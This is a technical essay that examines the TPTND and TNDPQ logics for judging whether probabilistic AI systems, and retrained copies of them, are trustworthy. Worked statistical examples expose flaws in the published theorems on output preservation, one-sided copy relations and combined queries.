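D'Asaro and colleagues let the user choose the threshold ε(n), which can depend on the application as well as the number of trials. They suggest a 95% *confidence interval*, a range calculated from the sample by a method that captures the true probability in 95% of samples. In their worked examples, they calculate an exact interval around the observed frequency and check whether it contains the reference probability. If an unknown die shows a 5 in five of ten throws, the interval runs from 0.19 to 0.81, which excludes 1/6, so the verdict is UTrust. If 20 more throws produce three 5s, the total is 8 in 30. The interval then runs from 0.12 to 0.46, which includes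 1/6, so the verdict changes to Trust.

The examples do not quite follow the written rule. For one head in ten tosses, the exact interval runs from 0.0025 to 0.445, so it extends much further above the observed 0.10 than below it. A single number ε(n) cannot describe that. In larger samples the difference is small unless the probability is near 0 or 1, and the threshold is then roughly

ε(n) = 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

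The square root is the *standard error*, a measure of how far a frequency typically falls from the true probability in n trials. Four cases show how the rule works:

| Reference | Observed | Trials | Standard error | ε(n) | Gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 100 | 0.050 | 0.098 | 0.20 | UTrust |
| 0.35 | 0.30 | 100 | 0.048 | 0.093 | 0.05 | Trust |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 100 | 0.049 | 0.096 | 0.08 | Trust |
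| 0.60 | 0.52 | 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.08 | UTrust |

Thirty heads in 100 tosses is four standard errors below the 50 expected from a fair coin. A fair coin produces a result this extreme in fewer than one in 10,000 series of 100 tosses. If the reference probability is 0.35, the same result is only about one standard error below the expected count.

The last two rows could describe M3. The gap of 0.08 is about 1.6 standard errors in a sample of 100 and about 5.2 in a sample of 1,000, so the same approval rate passes the test with the smaller sample and fails it with the larger one.

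The third row also shows a problem with the elimination rule ET. From Trust, it derives a range for M3's approval rate that is centred on the reference, from 0.504 to 0.696. This range excludes a true rate of 0.45, which would easily explain 52 approvals in 100, but includes 0.69, which would put 52 approvals more than three standard errors below the expected number. An interval around the observed frequency, from 0.42 to 0.62, describes the evidence better.

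The checker also has to choose the reference before she sees the sample, because every sample passes when tested against the value that fits it best. D'Asaro and colleagues test a coin that lands heads once in ten tosses. It fails against 0.5, then passes against an assumed bias of 0.3. This is fine as a test of a second hypothesis, but their rule for choosing among hypotheses, *contraction*, can also pick the value that fits the sample best.

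### The safety results and their assumptions

D'Asaro and colleagues prove that the frequency of an output approaches its theoretical probability as the number of trials grows, and that this remains true after the logical operations. The proof uses the strong law of large numbers, so it requires independent trials with a constant probability. It also assumes that the context describes the process correctly, which is what the checker wants to find out when the system is opaque.

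Another theorem is that every calculation on samples corresponds to a proof in the calculus. The most important result for a checker is *output preservation*, which means that if each observed frequency is within ε of its probability, the result of applying the "and" rule or either "if" rule is also within ε of its probability. As a corollary, combining trusted samples by these rules gives a trusted result. Both results exclude "or" because two small errors can add up.

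But the same thing happens with "and", so the theorem is wrong as stated. Suppose two independent processes each have a reference probability of 0.90 and an observed frequency of 0.95, a gap of 0.05. The reference for the pair is 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, but the product of the frequencies is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, a gap of more than 0.09. The gap between the products can come close to the sum of the two original gaps, though according to the proof it never exceeds the larger one.

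The corollary fails too. With 100 trials each, both processes pass, because the observed 0.95 is about 1.7 standard errors from the reference 0.90. The pair is about 2.4 standard errors from its reference and gets UTrust. Eliminating "if" has the same problem because it uses the same multiplication. Of the three rules on the list, only the introduction of "if", which leaves the number unchanged, is safe. The preprint by D'Asaro and colleagues also lists the subtraction rule for "or", which the journal version omits. A checker should therefore test a combined result directly, even if every part has passed.

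The last theorem, *progress*, says that with enough trials a process either becomes trustworthy or is untrustworthy. Its proof keeps the threshold fixed while the number of trials grows. But the 95% threshold shrinks as the sample grows, and a fair die still fails about 5% of tests, however many throws each test contains. If someone kept throwing the die and recalculated the verdict after each throw, the verdict would never settle. D'Asaro and colleagues write that longer samples can make wrong verdicts as rare as one likes, but this is true only of passing a biased die, not of failing a fair one. The theorem would hold for a threshold that shrinks more slowly, for example in proportion to 1/∛n, where n is the number of trials.

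### Why passing the test is weak evidence

The main objection to the trust rule is that a small sample passes too easily. A sample with three approvals in ten cases passes against a reference of 0.60, even though the observed rate is half the expected one. The exact 95% interval for this sample is 0.07 to 0.65, which contains 0.60. With so few cases, the result can also depend on the formula for the standard error. If the checker calculates it from the reference, the gap is 1.94 standard errors, just under the limit. If she calculates it from the observed 0.30, as textbooks often do, the sample fails.

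The CV example has the same weakness. D'Asaro and colleagues accept a shortlist of ten with two women as a fair reflection of the Italian population, but reject one of 30 with seven women, even though its share of women is higher. A supplier could therefore improve its chances of getting a certificate of trustworthiness by submitting fewer cases.

In this calculus, trust therefore means that the data have not ruled out the reference probability, though they may fit another probability better. Suppose a checker gives equal prior weight to approval rates of 0.60 and 0.50, then sees 52 approvals in 100 cases. The trust rule accepts 0.60, but Bayesian updating lowers the weight on 0.60 from 0.50 to 0.23.

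The standard statistical solution to this problem is *equivalence testing*, which drug regulators use to check that generic medicines behave like the originals. The checker first fixes a tolerance, say ε = 0.05, and assumes that the system differs from the reference by at least that much. She accepts a match only if the data rule this out. To test this, she calculates a 90% confidence interval around the observed frequency and checks that all of it lies within the tolerance, which is between 0.55 and 0.65 for a reference probability of 0.6. The level is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error.

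| Approvals | 90% interval | Trust rule at 95% | Equivalence test, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 0.087 to 0.607 | Trust | match not shown |
| 52 of 100 | 0.438 to 0.602 | Trust | match not shown |
| 60 of 100 | 0.519 to 0.681 | Trust | match not shown |
| 520 of 1,000 | 0.494 to 0.546 | UTrust | match not shown |
| 600 of 1,000 | 0.575 to 0.625 | Trust | match |
| 5,900 of 10,000 | 0.582 to 0.598 | UTrust | match |

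The two methods disagree in four of the six rows. The last row shows that the trust rule can also be too strict. An approval rate of 0.59 is close enough to 0.60 for most purposes, but in a sample of 10,000 the gap of 0.01 exceeds the threshold. Almost no copy of a real system has exactly the same probabilities as its original, so nearly every copy would fail the 95% rule in a large enough sample.

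Equivalence testing can require a large sample, as the third row shows. Even an exact match of 60 in 100 does not pass, and at this tolerance no sample of fewer than about 260 applicants can. A bank with few applicants in a subgroup may never be able to show a match, but it would at least know that it had not shown one.

TPTND can partly accommodate this approach, since the user chooses ε(n). For a reference of 0.60 and a tolerance of 0.05, the threshold would be

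ε(n) = 0.05 − 1.645 × √(0.60 × 0.40/n)

which *grows* with the sample, from 0.025 at 1,000 trials to 0.042 at 10,000. The difficulty is that the calculus has only two verdicts. With this threshold, a sample of 60 in 100 would get UTrust, which suggests that something is wrong with the system when the checker merely has too little data. The 520 approvals in 1,000 are a different matter, since that whole interval lies below 0.55 and is good evidence of a real difference. A usable version would need a third verdict, "undecided", and two thresholds instead of one.

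### Programs, possible worlds and proof-checkers

Two related systems from the Milan group describe the same check in other ways. One, Genco and Primiero's 2023 λ-calculus, represents it as a program. A λ-calculus is a minimal programming language in which programs are functions and running one means rewriting it step by step. Theirs can express an experiment that runs another program many times and then evaluates trust in the result, and it includes a measure of confidence in the check. But it has no basic operations for combining probabilistic events, so TPTND is better suited to complex queries.

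Kubyshkina and Primiero (2024), in *A possible worlds semantics for trustworthy non-deterministic computations*, describe when a trust statement is true, independently of the rules for proving it. They use a theoretical model, which contains the ideal distribution of outputs, and an empirical model, which contains the actual runs, each as a separate "world". They merge the two models and compare the observed frequency with the ideal probability. Their main result is that the statements provable in the calculus TPTND match those that hold in the models. This gives the rules a clear meaning, but it does not help with choosing a sensible threshold.

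Kubyshkina and Primiero open with a simulated die that produces a 3 three times in 18 throws, a 1 once and a 5 eight times. They call it trustworthy for 3 but not for 1 or 5, since an ideal die would show each face about three times. The verdict on 5 is sound, because a fair die shows a given face eight or more times in only about 0.5% of such series. But it shows a given face at most once in about 17% of them, so the 95% rule would return Trust for 1, and the verdict on 1 therefore depends on the choice of rule. Each verdict applies to a single output, so a system can pass on one output and fail on another, as this die does on 3 and 5.

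The same group has begun to implement the approach in software, with an early tool called BRIO for detecting bias. A proof-checker for TPTND is planned but not yet built. SecureND, the older logic without probabilities, has one in Coq, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. D'Asaro and colleagues propose to extend this work to probabilistic computations, possibly using the λ-calculus. Checking the proof of output preservation in Coq would have exposed its faulty inequality.

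## Four ways in which a copy can match its original

The trust rules of TPTND compare one observed frequency with one reference probability. When the reference is an earlier system, it supplies a probability for every value of the target variable. The checker must then decide which of these probabilities a copy must reproduce, and whether errors in one direction matter less than errors in the other. Ceragioli and Primiero define four relations between a copy and its original for this purpose. Each relation applies to one condition list and one target variable, so comparing two systems on a whole population requires repeating the check for every list.

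### What changes in a copy

In TNDPQ, a copy can have a new learning algorithm B and the same training set Γ, or the same algorithm A and a new training set Δ. The bank's M2 has new settings, which have to count as a new algorithm in this scheme, and M3 has a new training set.

Ceragioli and Primiero change only one of the two at a time to isolate its effect on the answers. A bank that wants to change both can do so in two steps, with a comparison after each.

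Two models can also give different answers when they were trained with the same algorithm on the same data, because training often involves random choices, such as the starting weights of a neural network. The notation does not represent this randomness. The bank should therefore train M1 again on the same data and measure how much the answers change. If they change by 0.02, then a difference of 0.02 between M1 and M3 is no evidence about the branch's data.

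A match can be evidence about the part that changed. Suppose a credit scorer seems free of bias, and the bank doesn't know whether this comes from a protection in the algorithm or from fair data. The bank trains a different algorithm on the same data and gets the same answers. Ceragioli and Primiero take this as a reason to think the data are fair and the algorithm's protections are not responsible. The inference is fairly weak, because both algorithms could contain a protection.

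One example of changing the training set is to train a diagnostic system separately on patients from two hospitals. If the two versions give the same answers, the two groups of patients may have similar correlations between symptoms and diseases, or the algorithm may be good at ignoring accidental correlations. To tell these explanations apart, the checker needs more training sets and test cases.

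A mismatch can be more conclusive than a match. Suppose two sentencing systems use the same algorithm. One learns from cases in which offenders who differ only in race received the same sentence, and the other from cases in which they did not. If only the first system treats such offenders alike, the algorithm does not ignore race, because an algorithm that ignored race would treat them alike whatever the data.

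How much a match proves also depends on the condition list. If the training data contain 10,000 applicants who fit the list, and 60% of them got a loan, almost any reasonable algorithm will return about 0.60. If only five past applicants fit it, each algorithm has to generalise from other cases, so agreement is more surprising.

### The definitions

Let f be the probability that the original assigns to a value, and g the probability that the copy assigns to it. For every relation except the strictest, the person checking the copy first selects the values that matter for her purpose, called the *relevant* values.

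| Relation | Relevant values | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Justifiably Trustworthy | g = f | g = f |
| Equally Trustworthy | g = f | no condition |
| Weakly Trustworthy | g ≥ f, and g is 0 exactly when f is 0 | g is 0 exactly when f is 0 |
| Almost Trustworthy | g ≥ f | no condition |

The condition about zeros means that the same values are possible in both systems. Ceragioli and Primiero illustrate the definitions with software that estimates how severe a patient's hepatitis is. The possible values are absent, minor, moderate, major and extreme, and the last three are relevant. They give no numbers, but the following ones fit:

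| System | Absent | Minor | Moderate | Major | Extreme | Relation to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | |
| Copy 1 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Equally |
| Copy 2 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 | Weakly |
| Copy 3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Almost |

Copy 1 differs from the original only in how it divides a probability of 0.70 between "absent" and "minor". A doctor who acts only on moderate or worse cases would not notice the difference, but Copy 1 would be a bad copy for a doctor who gives patients with minor hepatitis a follow-up appointment. LUCI Lab argues more generally that a copy needs to match its target only at the level of detail that the task requires.

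Copy 2 gives all three relevant values a higher probability than the original does, so their total rises from 0.30 to 0.40. Ceragioli and Primiero justify accepting this with a precautionary principle. If doctors use the system to decide who should have further tests, an unnecessary test is usually less harmful than a missed case.

Copy 3 has no output for minor hepatitis, which counts as giving it probability 0, so it is Almost but not Weakly Trustworthy. Its minor cases have moved to the more severe values and not to "absent". Ceragioli and Primiero remark that this must have happened in a similar example, but the definition of Almost Trustworthy does not require it. A copy with 0.60, 0, 0.20, 0.13 and 0.07 is also Almost Trustworthy, and it moves half of the probability of "minor" to "absent".

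The difference between Weakly and Almost Trustworthy can be very small in practice. Many neural classifiers calculate probabilities with softmax, a formula that gives every value a probability above 0. If Copy 3 gave "minor" a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0, and "absent" 0.4999, it would be Weakly Trustworthy, though a doctor would not notice the difference.

### Problems with one-sided comparison

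The examples in Ceragioli and Primiero describe copies that overestimate the severe cases slightly, but the definitions do not limit the overestimate. Consider a copy that gives the same patient

0, 0, 0.15, 0.10, 0.75

This copy is Almost Trustworthy because no relevant value has fallen, even though it rules out a healthy liver for a patient who had an even chance of one under the original. If the values were 0.01, 0.01, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.73, it would also be Weakly Trustworthy. A hospital that relied on either relation could treat healthy people for extreme hepatitis.

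To prevent relevant values from rising, Ceragioli and Primiero suggest selecting the complement, here "absent" and "minor", and requiring that these do not fall. This limits only the total. A copy with 0.50, 0.20, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.28 passes, since the three severe values still add up to 0.30, but the probability of extreme hepatitis has risen from 0.05 to 0.28. A direct limit is safer:

f ≤ g ≤ f + ε

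At ε = 0.05, Copy 2 passes and Copy 3 fails, because its value for "moderate" is 0.10 too high.

The one-sided relations can also be too strict. Suppose a copy returns 0.50, 0.20, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. It moves 0.10 from "moderate" to "extreme", so it is more cautious than the original, but it fails because the probability of "moderate" has fallen. When the values have a natural order, comparing the probabilities of "moderate or worse", "major or worse" and "extreme" makes more sense. The original gives these 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the copy gives 0.30, 0.25 and 0.15, so none has fallen.

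The checker must choose the relevant values before she sees the copy's answers. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so if the copy gives some values a lower probability than the original does, it must give at least one other value a higher one. Every copy is therefore Almost Trustworthy with respect to at least one value, and a supplier who could choose the value afterwards would always pass.

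One-sided comparison has the advantage of letting a copy improve on its original. Suppose M1 approves applicants from one ethnic group with probability 0.40, and M3 approves them with probability 0.55. M3 is Weakly Trustworthy if "yes" is the relevant value, although it is not an equal copy. But the check does not compare one group with another. If M3 also raised the approval probability of a favoured group from 0.70 to 0.95, it would pass for both groups even though the gap between them would widen from 0.30 to 0.40.

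### How the relations are connected

A Justifiably Trustworthy copy meets all the other definitions, whichever values are relevant. Any copy that is Equally or Weakly Trustworthy is also Almost Trustworthy, but neither of the two implies the other. Copy 1 is both Equally and Weakly Trustworthy, while Copy 2 is Weakly but not Equally Trustworthy. A copy with probabilities 0.70, 0, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 is Equally but not Weakly Trustworthy, because "minor" is no longer possible.

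Ceragioli and Primiero point out that the differences disappear when all n values are relevant. If no probability may fall, none can rise either, because the total has to stay at 1, so even the weakest relation requires full equality.

For Equally Trustworthy copies, equality on n − 1 relevant values is enough to guarantee equality on all n. If a copy agrees with the original on "minor", "moderate", "major" and "extreme", whose probabilities add up to 0.50, then "absent" must have the remaining 0.50. With a yes/no variable such as the loan, equality on "yes" is enough. For the one-sided relations, n − 1 values are not enough, because the probabilities of "minor", "moderate", "major" and "extreme" could all rise while that of "absent" falls.

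These arguments assume that each system's probabilities add up to 1. They do not add up to 1 for a system like Jev, which gives separate yes/no answers, so the checker has to compare every value.

The two equality relations are symmetric, so if one system matches another, the second also matches the first. The one-sided relations can hold in only one direction. For example, Copy 2 is Weakly Trustworthy with respect to the original, but the reverse fails because the original's three relevant values are all lower than Copy 2's. If two systems are each Almost Trustworthy with respect to the other, they agree exactly on the relevant values.

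All four relations are also *transitive*. If a second copy matches the first copy, and the first matches the original, the second copy matches the original in the same way. Both comparisons must use the same relevant values. If one hospital checks "moderate" and "major", and the next hospital checks "major" and "extreme" on its own copy, only the result for "major" carries over.

Two copies of the same original are harder to compare with each other than with the original. Ceragioli and Primiero prove one positive result, which covers Copy 1 and Copy 3. Copy 1 has the original's relevant probabilities, and Copy 3 does not fall below these, so Copy 3 is Almost Trustworthy with respect to Copy 1. Two copies that both overestimate may not be related in this way. For example, Copy 2 and a copy that gives 0.45, 0.15, 0.16, 0.11 and 0.13 are both Weakly Trustworthy with respect to the original,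 but Copy 2 is higher on "moderate" and lower on "extreme", so neither is even Almost Trustworthy with respect to the other.

### Chains of copies

Organisations retrain their systems repeatedly, and each copy can become the original of the next. Ceragioli and Primiero prove that two identical systems can each begin an endless chain in which every copy is Almost Trustworthy with respect to the one before, but the two chains never fully agree again. The theorem requires only that some irrelevant value has a probability above 0 at the start.

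Their proof constructs the chains. At each step, one chain moves half of the remaining probability of an irrelevant value to a relevant value, and the other chain moves a third. Suppose there is one relevant value, with probability 0.40, and one irrelevant value, with 0.60. After i steps, the relevant value has probability

1 − 0.60 × (1/2)ⁱ in one chain and 1 − 0.60 × (2/3)ⁱ in the other.

| Step | Moving a half | Moving a third | Gap |
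|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.850 | 0.733 | 0.117 |
| 3 | 0.925 | 0.822 | 0.103 |
| 5 | 0.981 | 0.921 | 0.060 |
| 8 | 0.998 | 0.977 | 0.021 |

The theorem states only that the two probabilities are never equal after a finite number of steps. Ceragioli and Primiero call the chains "diverging", but the gap is largest at step 2 and then shrinks towards 0, because both probabilities tend to 1. By step 6 the two systems would match at a tolerance of 0.05, but their probabilities of about 0.99 and 0.95 are so far from the original's 0.40 that both are useless as copies of it. Two distant copies can therefore agree with each other when neither is still close to the original.

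A simpler pair of chains does move apart permanently. One consists of perfect copies, which stay at 0.40, and the other moves half of the remaining probability at each step. The gap between them grows from 0.30 to 0.45 to 0.525 and tends to 0.60. This pair also satisfies the theorem, since a perfect copy is Almost Trustworthy.

The theorem shows only that such chains are possible, and a real series of copies may stay close together. The more practical danger is that a one-sided rule makes errors accumulate in one direction. Suppose each retraining randomly moves the relevant probability up or down by 0.02, and a hospital rejects every copy in which it has fallen. After ten accepted copies, the probability has risen from 0.40 to 0.60, although the training process has no upward tendency.

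Weakly Trustworthy copies can form the same chains, because repeated halving never reduces a probability to 0. In a chain of Equally Trustworthy copies, only the probabilities of irrelevant values can change. In the hepatitis case, moving half of the probability of "minor" to "absent" at each step raises "absent" to 0.60 and then 0.65, and lowers "minor" to 0.10 and then 0.05, while the severe values keep their original probabilities. Such a chain needs at least two irrelevant values with probabilities above 0, because a single one could not change while the relevant probabilities stayed fixed.

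### What a tolerance does

The definitions in Ceragioli and Primiero require exact equality or a strict lower limit, which a retrained system will rarely meet. A checker would normally allow a tolerance ε, but a match within ε is not transitive. Suppose M1 approves a group with probability 0.60, and three successive copies approve it with probabilities 0.56, 0.52 and 0.48. Each copy matches the one it was made from at ε = 0.05, but the last differs from M1 by 0.12.

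In general, the distance between the first and last systems is at most the sum of the steps:

|pₖ − p₀| ≤ |p₁ − p₀| + |p₂ − p₁| + … + |pₖ − pₖ₋₁| ≤ kε

If each of k successive copies is within ε of the one before, the last can be as far as kε from the original. For ten copies at ε = 0.05, that distance is 0.50. It is reached only if every copy shifts by the full ε in the same direction. If each shift of 0.05 were equally likely to go up or down, independently of the others, a typical distance after ten copies would be about 0.16, because independent errors grow with the square root of the number of copies. A credit scorer's errors may not be independent, since its decisions determine which applicants have a repayment record in the next training set.

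The best protection is to keep the original and compare every copy with it. All copies then stay within ε of the original and within 2ε of one another, however many there are. If the original no longer exists, the bank has to divide its tolerance among the steps. For ten successive copies to end within 0.05 of the original, each step may differ by at most 0.005. If the system outputs only decisions, this requires a much larger sample, because the sample needed for an equivalence test grows with the inverse square of the tolerance. At a reference probability of 0.60, the minimum sample rises from about 260 applicants to about 26,000.

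A tolerance also weakens the argument that agreement on all values but one forces full equality. Compare the hepatitis original with a copy that gives

0.70, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, 0

The four values from "minor" to "extreme" are each within 0.05 of the original, but "absent" has risen by 0.20. With n values and a tolerance of ε, the value that the checker leaves out can be off by as much as (n − 1)ε. The copy also gives extreme hepatitis a probability of 0, and still passes because the tolerance of 0.05 is as large as the original probability. Rare but serious values therefore need their own, smaller tolerance.

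### Exact, inexact and approximate copies

In 2018, before TNDPQ, Angius and Primiero distinguished three grades of copy for ordinary programs in *The Logic of Identity and Copy for Computational Artefacts*. They represent a program's specification as a *transition system*, a diagram of the states the program can be in and the steps between them.

An *exact copy* and its original can each match every step of the other, a relation logicians call bisimulation. An *inexact copy* can do everything the original can and may do more. This one-way relation is called simulation. An *approximate copy* shares some behaviours with the original, but each may also have others.

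The grade of a copy determines which of the original's guarantees carry over. A *safety property* is a guarantee that something bad never happens, and a *liveness property* is a guarantee that something good eventually does. If a text editor never closes a file without saving it, an inexact copy might still close a file unsaved through a command that the original lacks. Angius and Primiero, in *Copying safety and liveness properties of computational artefacts*, find that only exact copies are certain to preserve both kinds of property. For the other grades, they provide two algorithms that check whether a given copy preserves them.

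Exact copying is symmetric and transitive, like TNDPQ's two equality relations. Inexact copying is transitive but not symmetric, like its two one-sided relations. Approximate copying is symmetric but not transitive, like its match within a tolerance. Angius and Primiero observe that in a series of objects, each resembling the one before, eventually an object no longer resembles the first. The three bank copies that drift from 0.60 to 0.48 are a numerical example.

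However, the older grades concern what a program *can* do, not how often it does it. A fair die and a loaded one have the same six possible results, so they would count as exact copies. Copy 2 would also be exact, since it can give the same five diagnoses as the original. Copy 3 would be approximate, because it can never output "minor". Of the four relations in TNDPQ, only Weakly Trustworthy has a separate condition about what is possible.

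Manganini and Primiero (2026), in *Defining Formal Validity Criteria for Machine Learning Models*, adapt bisimulation, simulation and approximate simulation to learned systems. They formulate weaker, probabilistic versions of these relations and derive three validity criteria from them. In her doctoral thesis, *Bias and Miscomputation*, Manganini (2025) argues that the older relations need to change because learned systems are non-deterministic and opaque.

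Ceragioli and Primiero present their four relations as the forms of trust that go with these *weak morphisms*, mappings between systems that preserve structure only partly, but they do not prove a correspondence. The four relations compare a copy with its original, while the validity criteria of Manganini and Primiero concern how well a model represents its target system. For a credit scorer, the target would be the actual repayment behaviour of applicants. According to them, the target is no longer directly available for investigation, whereas the original of a copy usually is.

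## Which matches survive when queries are combined

The four relations cover one target variable at a time, but a hospital may also want to know how likely a patient is to have both chickenpox and severe hepatitis, or neither. Checking would take much less work if a copy that matches on the simple queries always matched on the combined ones. Ceragioli and Primiero prove when this holds for exact matches. They do not cover matches within a tolerance, where small differences can grow a great deal when queries are combined.

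The hospital cannot check every combined query one by one. If chickenpox and hepatitis each have five degrees of severity, from absent to extreme, there are 25 pairs of severities, and every combined query about the two diseases picks out a set of these pairs. There are 2²⁵ such sets, or about 34 million, for each patient.

### Building queries up and taking them apart

Ceragioli and Primiero call a judgement a *logical construction* of simpler ones if an analyst can derive it from them using only the introduction rules for the target, and a *logical deconstruction* if she uses only the elimination rules for the target. Going from the two separate diseases to the pair is a construction, and recovering one disease from the pair is a deconstruction. Each derivation stays within one system. To compare a copy with its original, she carries out the same derivation for each and compares the conclusions.

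| Relation | Construction | Deconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Justifiably Trustworthy (all values equal) | survives | survives |
| Equally Trustworthy (relevant values equal) | survives | survives |
| Weakly Trustworthy (relevant values at least as high, same zeros) | survives "if", "and" and exclusive "or", but not "not" | does not survive |
| Almost Trustworthy (relevant values at least as high) | survives "if", "and" and exclusive "or", but not "not" | does not survive |

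The two equality relations survive because each rule uses a fixed formula to calculate its conclusion from its premises. Equal premises therefore give equal conclusions, provided the analyst applies the same rules in the same order to both systems.

For the Equally Trustworthy relation, deconstruction also requires a match on *every* premise of the elimination rule. Suppose the original gives 0.45 for "married" and 0.10 for "divorced", and the copy gives 0.40 and 0.15. Both give 0.55 for "married or divorced", but they differ on "married". Ceragioli and Primiero word their theorem as if a match on a complex value carried over to all its parts, but their proof supports this only if the part the analyst subtracts also matches.

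### Copies that are only "at least as high"

Let f and g be two of the original's probabilities, and let f′ and g′ be the copy's. If f′ ≥ f and g′ ≥ g, then

f′ + g′ ≥ f + g and f′ × g′ ≥ f × g

because probabilities are never negative. This covers exclusive "or" and "and", and the rule for "if" leaves the number unchanged. So a copy that never underestimates the relevant values does not underestimate what an analyst builds from them with these three connectives. For "and", she must also have compared the conditional probability that the rule multiplies.

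"Not" reverses the inequality:

f′ ≥ f implies 1 − f′ ≤ 1 − f

Ceragioli and Primiero illustrate this with a copy that does not underestimate major and extreme cases of either disease. The numbers here are made up to fit their example and treat the diseases as independent. The original and the copy both give major chickenpox a probability of 0.15 and extreme chickenpox 0.05. Both give major hepatitis 0.10, but the original gives extreme hepatitis 0.05 and the copy gives it 0.15.

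The probability that one disease is extreme and the other at least major is 0.015 in the original and 0.035 in the copy, so the copy's estimate is still more cautious. But the probability that chickenpox is at least major and hepatitis is not extreme is 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19 in the original and only 0.20 × 0.85 = 0.17 in the copy. A doctor who ran this query on the copy to find patients for a treatment that is unsafe in extreme hepatitis would miss some whom the original would have found.

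Deconstruction fails because subtraction and division also reverse the inequality for one of the two premises. Ceragioli and Primiero illustrate subtraction with an "or" that has probability 0.6 in both systems. If one part has probability 0.2 in the original and 0.3 in the copy, the other part has probability 0.4 in the original and 0.3 in the copy. The copy's probabilities are then at least as high as the original's for both premises but lower for the conclusion.

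They use the same numbers for division, but 0.6/0.2 and 0.6/0.3 are 3 and 2, which are not probabilities. The mistake is that an "and" can never be more probable than one of its parts. The point still stands with other numbers. Suppose both systems give 0.2 for "jaundice and severe hepatitis", and the probability of jaundice is 0.4 in the original and 0.5 in the copy. Then the probability of severe hepatitis in a patient with jaundice is

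0.2/0.4 = 0.5 in the original and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 in the copy.

The copy predicts more jaundice but the same number of patients with both conditions, so it underestimates the danger to a patient with jaundice. This is a serious gap in a relation meant to prevent missed cases.

In deconstruction, a Weakly Trustworthy copy loses the inequality but keeps the agreement about zeros, because the definition already requires the zeros to agree on every value of the variable. Ceragioli and Primiero argue that subtraction can also break the condition about zeros, since 0.6 − 0.6 is 0 and 0.6 − 0.2 is not, but this cannot happen between a Weakly Trustworthy copy and its original.

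### "Or" and "not" among the conditions

The theorems cover only the rules for the target. The rules for "or" and "not" in the condition list also calculate their conclusions by fixed formulas, so if all the premises match exactly, the conclusion does too. Two constructed examples show that these rules do not preserve the one-sided relations.

Suppose a blood test can have result A or result B, among others. Both systems give severe hepatitis a probability of 0.9 after result A and 0.1 after result B, and both give result A a probability of 0.5. They differ only on result B, which has probability 0.1 in the original and 0.5 in the copy. For a patient with "A or B", the rule gives

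(0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.77 in the original and

(0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.50 in the copy.

The copy's probabilities are at least as high for all four premises, but its probability for the conclusion is much lower, because more of the patients in the combined group have the less dangerous result. A hospital that used the combined group to decide on further tests could miss patients even though its copy had passed every simple check.

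"Not" fails in a similar way. Suppose the overall probability of severe hepatitis is 0.5 in both systems and half the patients have result A. If the probability after result A is 0.5 in the original and 0.9 in the copy, then the probability for patients without result A must be 0.5 in the original and 0.1 in the copy, because the two groups have to average to 0.5.

### Extending a match to a whole test set

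Ceragioli and Primiero extend each relation to a set of condition lists and a set of target variables by requiring it to hold for every pairing of a list with a variable. In their example, two diagnostic systems assess n patients for chickenpox, hepatitis and the risk of skin cancer. The checker specifies the relevant values for each variable, such as "within two years" for skin cancer. For every patient, an Almost Trustworthy copy must then give each relevant value a probability at least as high as the reference model does.

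Combining queries with "and" under the ordinary rule requires a probability with a longer condition list. To get the probability that a patient has both chickenpox and hepatitis, the analyst needs the probability of hepatitis for that patient *given chickenpox*. A test set of patient records does not contain this longer list, so a match on the test set does not cover it.

Ceragioli and Primiero solve this by assuming that the target variables are mutually independent and do not appear in any condition list. The analyst can then multiply the two plain probabilities and keep the original list, and all four relations carry over to conjunctions for the whole test set, with the same exception for "not". They see no such solution for "if", since introducing it always removes a fact from the list. The lack of one matters little, because "hepatitis, if chickenpox" has the same probability as "hepatitis"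 when the two are independent.

In one example, both systems give a patient a probability of 0.2 of having no chickenpox and 0.5 of having minor or moderate hepatitis. If the two conditions are independent in both systems, both give 0.1 for the combination. Without independence, the combination could have any probability from 0 to 0.2, so one system might give 0 and the other 0.2 even though their answers match on every simple query about this patient.

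Independence must hold in both systems and for each condition list. A copy with new training data may have picked up a dependence the original lacked. Ceragioli and Primiero define independence for two variables, and checking every pair is not enough when there are three or more. Suppose three symptoms each have probability 0.5. In the original they are all independent, so all three occur together with probability 0.125. In the copy, the first two are independent, and the third occurs exactly when only one of the first two occurs. Any two of the copy's symptoms are still independent, and the systems agree on every single symptom and every pair, but the three symptoms never occur together in the copy.

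An analyst can test independence by querying hepatitis with and without chickenpox in the list. But those queries already give her the conditional probabilities that the ordinary rule needs, so she can compare those directly. Assuming independence saves work only if she has some other reason to believe it. Many systems also score each disease separately and have no probability for the combination. If the analyst chooses to multiply the scores, a match on the product shows only that two of her own calculations agree.

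### How small differences grow

Now suppose the simple answers match only within a tolerance ε. The bounds below follow from the rules but do not appear in Ceragioli and Primiero.

"If" leaves a difference unchanged. So does "not", since 1 − f′ differs from 1 − f by exactly as much as f′ differs from f. A two-sided tolerance is therefore safe under the one connective that breaks the one-sided relations. Sums and differences can double the error, because two differences of up to ε can add up. For a product,

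f′g′ − fg = f′(g′ − g) + g(f′ − f)

and since f′ and g are at most 1, the right side is at most 2ε. This is the addition of errors that makes the output-preservation theorem of D'Asaro and colleagues false.

Division is more dangerous. Let h be the original's probability for an "and", g its probability for one part, and q′ = h′/g′ the copy's quotient. Then

h′/g′ − h/g = [(h′ − h) − q′(g′ − g)] / g

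Because q′ is at most 1, the numerator is at most 2ε, so the quotients can differ by up to 2ε/g. With ε = 0.01 and g = 0.05, this limit is 0.4, and the following example reaches it. Suppose the original gives probability 0.05 for "woman" and 0.03 for "woman and approved", and the copy gives 0.04 for both. Each of the copy's answers is within 0.01 of the original's, but the approval rate for women is 60% in the original and 100% in the copy.

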